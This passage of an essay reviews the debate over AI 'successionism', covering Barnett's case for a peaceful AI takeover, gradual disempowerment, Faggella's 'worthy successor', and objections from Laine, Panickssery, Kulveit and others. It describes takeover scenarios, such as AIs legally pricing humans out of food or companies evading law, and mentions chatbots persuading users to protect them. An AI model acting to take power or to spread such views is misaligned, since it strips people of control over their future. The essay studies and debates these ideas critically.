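Matthew Barnett, who cofounded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all jobs, thinks a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He objects to AIs taking power by violence, but not to AIs gaining legal rights, getting jobs, trading with us and ending up in charge because humans willingly handed power over. He also expects faster AI progress to bring medical advances that could save billions of lives. In 2023 he described a future in which humans retire, hand power to AIs and later lose control as the AIs'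 values drift, and he said it would be "very bad". He now says this is still his best guess at how things could go wrong, but that he should have distinguished violent from peaceful disempowerment.

A critic asked Barnett about AIs that legally buy up farmland until many people can't provide for themselves. Barnett replied that it would be bad if a large share of humanity died destitute, whether AIs or humans caused it. But he expects so much wealth that people could easily live on dividends, welfare, charity, help from family, and jobs where customers prefer a human. He therefore agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that a famine would be terrible even if it came about legally, and mostly disagrees with them about how likely it is.

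It depends on whether the dividends and welfare payments would continue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state that distributes the wealth from AI gains leverage over its citizens just as they lose theirs over it. They also mention that the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Barnett could reply that the aristocrats' descendants are still well off, and that the Duke of Westminster still owns much of Mayfair. But the aristocrats lived in a country that still needed people and continued to protect aristocratic property. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Barnett assumes much the same, so this doesn't help decide between the two sides.

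Barnett's word "willingly" is also ambiguous. A manager who replaces a worker with an AI does it willingly, but the worker may not feel the same way, and neither of them chose a world run by AIs. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wants to strengthen people's ability to organize and to learn how to steer civilization as a whole. If he succeeded, people could at least accept or refuse such a world together.

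Alexander's essay doesn't settle this, because he asks whether the AI *wants* to replace us by force, and in gradual disempowerment perhaps nobody wants the result. One way to extend his rule would be to draw on John Locke, who made life, liberty and property famous and said that people could claim unowned land where they left "enough, and as good" for others. AIs would break that condition if they priced humans out of food, but probably not if they settled empty galaxies and left us the Earth. Alexander doesn't seem to mind peaceful extinction in itself, since the humans in his optimistic story may die out.

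### Is a successor we can be proud of one we can trust?

Alexander ends by claiming that making a successor we can be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we can trust to decide humanity's fate. This is partly right, because both require developers to be able to give an AI the values they intend and check that they have succeeded. If they can't, they'll get whatever values training happens to produce, and they shouldn't expect those to include a love of philosophy or respect for other people's rights.

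But consciousness doesn't fit the claim so well. An AI that felt nothing could still keep its promises and look after people faithfully for a million years, though on Alexander's view it would be a sad thing to leave the universe to. A conscious AI could also be completely untrustworthy. Carlsmith notes that the paperclip story works just as well if the maximizer is conscious, and human history includes many conquerors who were conscious and loved art. Finding out whether an AI feels anything is a different research problem from making it honest, and progress on one might not help much with the other.

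The two aims could conflict, because the easiest AI to trust may be one that wants nothing for itself, while Alexander's ideal successors have hopes and dreams of their own. If people can't pursue both aims at once, it makes sense to work on trust first. A trustworthy AI could help us find out which minds are conscious, and we could put off the question of succession until we knew.

### Five futures

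The table applies all of these tests to five futures. Some entries are guesses, because Alexander describes only some of these futures, and none completely.

| Future | Conscious? | Individuals? | Art and curiosity? | Peaceful? | Trustworthy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | No | No | No | No | No | Catastrophic (Alexander) |
| Conscious conqueror | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Resist it (Alexander on aliens; inferred for AI) |
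| Peaceful hive mind | Yes | No | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Doubtful, but no grounds for war (inferred) |
| Unconscious, lawful economy | No | Companies, but no minds | No | Yes | Only while the law holds | Pointless (Alexander on the automated economy; inferred for a lawful one) |
| Optimistic story | Presumably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Basically fine (Alexander) |

The hive mind is hard to judge because Alexander doesn't say how much individuality matters when everything else goes well. If the hive mind leaves people alone and enjoys its music, his objections to it seem fairly weak.

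The lawful economy is harder to accept. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander doubted that such an economy would stay lawful. He thought that telling a superintelligent company to make money and obey the regulations amounts to challenging it to find a loophole, and that a smart enough company always will. His most hopeful idea was that the companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth, and that this might involve not killing all humans. Suppose they do, and people live comfortably on their dividends until the last of them dies of old age. Nobody has violated anyone's rights, so the objection to force doesn't apply. But Alexander's worry about consciousness still applies in full, because once the last human dies, nobody is left to enjoy what the companies make.

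## How have others answered the question since?

Few writers seem to have answered Alexander by name outside the comment thread under his Astral Codex Ten essay. Two bloggers did so within days, and later writers have mostly discussed the same question without mentioning him.

Andrew Nelson's *Merging with Artificial General Intelligences* (2024), published the day after the essay, disputes the claim that people have never merged with their tools. Nelson points out that the smell of a childhood home can bring back memories, that a glance at a map can help him make sense of a half-remembered city, and that he feels more confident in a suit. He would call all of this merging, because some part of the mind works worse without the smell, the map or the suit. On this view, we have already started merging with recommendation algorithms and chatbots, and going further is a matter of degree.

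This is a looser version of a well-known idea in philosophy. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that if a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory, the notebook is part of his mind. They required that he always have it with him and automatically trust it, which rules out the suit. But neither version addresses Alexander's point that AIs alone would soon outperform any human–AI combination. If anything, Nelson's definition makes merging less attractive, because a mind that stops working without the machine sounds more dependent than upgraded.

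Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his weekly AI newsletter. He thought Alexander had tried very hard to be fair to people who seemed crazy, although Mowshowitz agreed with more of their view than his tone suggested. He was sure that some far futures with almost no biological humans would be very good, and that people could conceivably reach one in an acceptable way. Like Alexander, he didn't expect this to happen by default. Alexander looked for a principle that would justify resisting, but Mowshowitz felt he didn't need one. He wanted humans to stay alive and in control for a while, and asserted that he was entitled to want that.

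Some later writers think Alexander wants successors to be too much like us, while others think he shouldn't accept replacement even by the successors he likes best.

### Does a successor need to resemble us?

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has probably written more in favor of succession than anyone else. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would be glad to have it take over. It should be conscious and keep expanding "potentia". He takes this word from the philosopher Spinoza and uses it for all the powers that living things have for keeping themselves going, from claws and wings to language, along with powers that nothing on Earth has yet. Potentia has been growing since the first cells, and he sees no reason why it should stop with us.

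Faggella keeps Alexander's condition about consciousness but drops the hope that successors will have art and politics we could recognize. He made his case in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Sigal Samuel attended and described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked why we shouldn't pass the flame to a better torch. The audience applauded loudly. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you."

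Over cocktails afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. By that standard, it would also be fine if humans died out and left only their libraries behind.

Vox calls the movement highly influential, and the guest list gives this some support. People came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy. But people can attend an event without agreeing with it, as Carson did. Much of the other evidence concerns rich technologists who like effective accelerationism. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the founder of effective accelerationism in a post that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Altman was boasting about speed, and the post doesn't address whether AI should replace humanity.

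A paperclip maximizer that had conquered the galaxy would have great powers of self-preservation, and so a lot of potentia, which leaves Faggella relying almost entirely on consciousness to rule it out. Rudolf Laine, a blogger who published a long series against successionism in 2026, thinks the problem is more general. He says technologists keep picking a scientific word for the thing that ultimately matters, and that each one gives absurd results when you maximize it. For example, one standard measure of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given thing. Random noise scores highest, because the only way to produce it is to spell it all out. If you maximize entropy instead, the ideal universe is a thin cloud of gas. Laine thinks Faggella avoided this problem only by inventing a term, potentia, that nobody can check.

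One of Laine's readers defended a gentler reading of potentia, as life growing more complex while respecting the individuals in it, rather than a quantity to maximize. On this reading, the useful question is what sort of process should run the future, whether or not humans are in charge of it. The reader admitted he couldn't speak for Faggella. But if this reading is right, the theory now includes Alexander's concern for individuals and gives little reason for letting humanity be replaced.

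The economist Robin Hanson also thinks people want their successors to be too much like them, but his reason is that human descendants wouldn't be that similar either. A medieval peasant would be appalled by much of what we believe about God, sex and authority. If change keeps speeding up, our distant descendants could differ from us far more than we differ from the peasant, whether they are biological or artificial. Hanson counts AIs as descendants because they inherit so much from the culture that makes them. He therefore suspects that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. He also warns that reliably stopping values from drifting would take a world government strong enough to stop much other change.

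Joe Carlsmith examined Hanson's argument in January 2024, in the same series of essays as his story about the law-abiding paperclip sect. He found parts of the argument unconvincing, but he thought Hanson had noticed something uncomfortable about wanting to control the values of everyone who comes later. He argued that the discomfort grows if, as many people who worry about AI believe, a slight difference in values becomes enormous once very powerful minds act on it. Two humans who nearly agree today might then end up looking like paperclip maximizers to each other. The fear of alien values would apply to other people's values too, and few of us want to see other people as that kind of threat.

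Hanson's comparison weakens the case for preferring any human future to any AI future. One reader of Laine's series said he felt no more attached to a human civilization 10,000 years from now than to an AI one, and it's hard to show that he is mistaken. But if our descendants would also fill the universe with something worthless, that is a second thing to worry about, and it doesn't make it any better for AI to do the same. Speed also matters, because over 10,000 years each generation gets to raise the next and argue with it, while a transition to AI might take a couple of decades and happen to people already alive.

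### Is it enough that the successor is better?

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, wouldn't agree to be replaced even by beings who are better than us. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't kill or sterilize her relatives to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she doesn't see why she should feel differently about her species. The objection she hears most often is that it's arbitrary to define value so that it requires humans made of meat. She agrees that this definition would be hard to justify, but says she doesn't hold it.

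She accepts some kinds of change, such as the evolution of chimp-like ancestors into humans, because each generation came from the last and nobody replaced anybody. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She would consider editing herself gene by gene into her own remote descendant, if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a good successor, but she objects to choosing one on the grounds that it's better than humanity.

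The llama example doesn't quite separate Panickssery's view from Alexander's, because sterilizing the chimps violates their rights however politely the llamas do it. The peaceful extinction that his own optimistic story allows is a better test. He can call it basically fine because nobody forces it on anyone, but Panickssery's preference gives her a reason to mind it.

Several readers objected that calling a preference hardwired doesn't justify it. One said that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another replied that this urge sabotages the other things we want, whereas we can usually favor our families without giving up much else. The first reader thought that favoring humans over AI successors would mean giving up more, because he also wants as much joy and as many kinds of mind as possible, and a world reserved for humans would have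 less of both. He added that people can love beings who aren't their kin. Before accepting a successor, he would want to meet it and feel what he feels when he watches a child play and learn.

That last suggestion is appealing but a little dangerous, because a company could design an AI to produce this feeling, and some people already feel it toward chatbots.

Panickssery has a better answer to the charge of prejudice. She said it would be odd to expect you to prefer her family to yours, but that you can both agree that people may prefer their own. This makes her loyalty look less like racism, since racists don't usually accept that other races may prefer their own. But AIs could then claim the same right to prefer other AIs.

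Laine begins by separating two kinds of "successionism" (a word he credits to the AI researcher Andrew Critch) that many arguments about succession blur. "Control successionism" is the view that human judgment shouldn't steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that the world could be just as good, or better, with only AIs, and no humans or other living things, left to experience it. If the humans in Alexander's optimistic story stay on Earth, they have lost control of nearly everything but are still around to enjoy things.

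Laine doesn't reject every loss of control. He thinks it's reasonable to expect AI to change how we govern ourselves, for example if officials could be AIs that provably can't take bribes. He is troubled by the idea that humans shouldn't decide what is good, even in their own lives. In practice, the milder loss of control could lead to the more serious one. Setting interest rates looks like a mere task, and so does deciding which patients get a hospital bed or which buildings an air force should bomb. A country could hand these tasks to AIs one at a time, each for a good reason, and find that AIs now ran much of its government, even if every citizen still lived a long and happy life.

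His best-known argument is that we can't list what makes a forest, love or happiness good, so if an AI increased every property on our list, we couldn't be sure that nothing had been lost. He imagines a stranger telling you, as you enjoy a walk in the woods, that plastic plants and drones could provide much more of whatever you like about the place. You say you like real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The stranger replies that advanced technology could give plastic plants more of all those properties, and that your attachment to real ones is backward. Laine thinks the stranger's argument is obviously bad, and worse when applied to love or happiness.

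One reader complained that Laine had made his case too easy by choosing plastic. The reader imagined a forest with redwood-sized trees that have natural handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms that light the paths, wolves and bears that never attack people, and no ticks or mosquitoes. The reader also pointed out that loggers have cut down 96 percent of the old-growth redwoods on America's West Coast, so the forests we are attached to are often poor versions of what used to be there, and asked whether it would be so bad to replace one of them with something better.

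Most people will think they would visit that forest, and the reader is right that a better one is conceivable. But he also said he wouldn't want to replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety has value, and the extreme form of succession would be like replacing every forest. The analogy also makes both sides look better by including a visitor, who can compare the two forests and go home afterwards. Humans are valuable to themselves as well as to any admirer, and after their extinction none would be left to make the comparison.

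Laine advises people to be somewhat territorial, meaning that they may protect themselves and pursue their goals without first proving that those goals are the best ones. The reader with the superforest answered that AI companies could say the same about their business plans, and that an AI could say it about the whole universe. This is a good objection to territoriality alone, which doesn't settle whose territory is whose. For that, Laine needs something like Alexander's rights to life, liberty and property. Alexander could adopt some of Laine's attachment to humans for cases where nobody's rights are at stake.

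Another of Panickssery's readers proposed dividing the universe. People with ordinary tastes, who want their friends and families to flourish in biological bodies, would get everything within a billion light-years, and people with more exotic ideas about value would get the rest. Panickssery answered that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about so that someone else has a small chance at utopia. She has a point, since the deal would be only as reliable as the AI enforcing it, and people would have to build that AI here.

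### Why does the idea appeal to people?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who also cowrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why people come to believe in succession and largely sets aside whether they're right. Kulveit starts from the discomfort of building AI. Most people who work on making AI more powerful have heard the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. It's also sad to imagine becoming obsolete and frightening to imagine extinction, and both clash with the experience of the last few centuries, when technology mostly made life better.

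People look for a story that relieves this tension, and according to Kulveit the ideal one would make AI developers heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. Successionism does all of this, and people can assemble it from ideas that are already popular. These sometimes include environmentalist guilt about what humans have done to the planet. They also include the idea, drawn from the struggle against racism, that excluding a new kind of mind is bigotry. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children", and Richard Sutton also compares them to children. Kulveit adds that AIs may spread successionism themselves, since a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can persuade people to protect and spread it.

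He acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common stories that relieve this tension. A developer can also decide that the risk is small, or that it's better for the good guys to build AI first.

None of this shows whether successionism is true, just as a treatment may work even if a patient believes in it because the alternative is too frightening. One commenter complained that it's bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of doom and had been making notes on it. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but gives his reasons only in an appendix.

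An explanation like Kulveit's can still make other people's confidence less persuasive. If many AI developers say they're at peace with being replaced, and they would need to feel that way whatever the facts were, their agreement isn't much evidence that they're right. But this depends on the explanation being correct, and Kulveit supports it with quotations, not surveys of what developers believe or feel. Laine offers a different explanation that fits about as well. He thinks people who grew up loving mathematics come to see its world as purer than ours, and are then tempted to look there for their values.

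Kulveit makes a more useful point in the appendix, where he says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the kind we'll get if we do nothing is good. Alexander accepts the first claim but rejects the second, so anyone who quotes his optimistic story as a reason to hurry is making the same mistake.

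The label "successionist" can also obscure people who oppose AI successors but want to become posthuman themselves, for example by uploading and redesigning their minds.

Several guests at Faggella's symposium were close to this position. Vox distinguishes transhumanists, who want to upgrade the species and keep some version of it going, from posthumanists, who want descendants that move beyond humanity. Transhumanists can fairly reply that changing yourself is different from being replaced, but that depends on everyone else being free to stay as they are and still have a decent life. A biologist at the cocktail party wanted AI to design the merger of humans and machines and then control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make it through, and for everyone else this would be hard to tell apart from succession.
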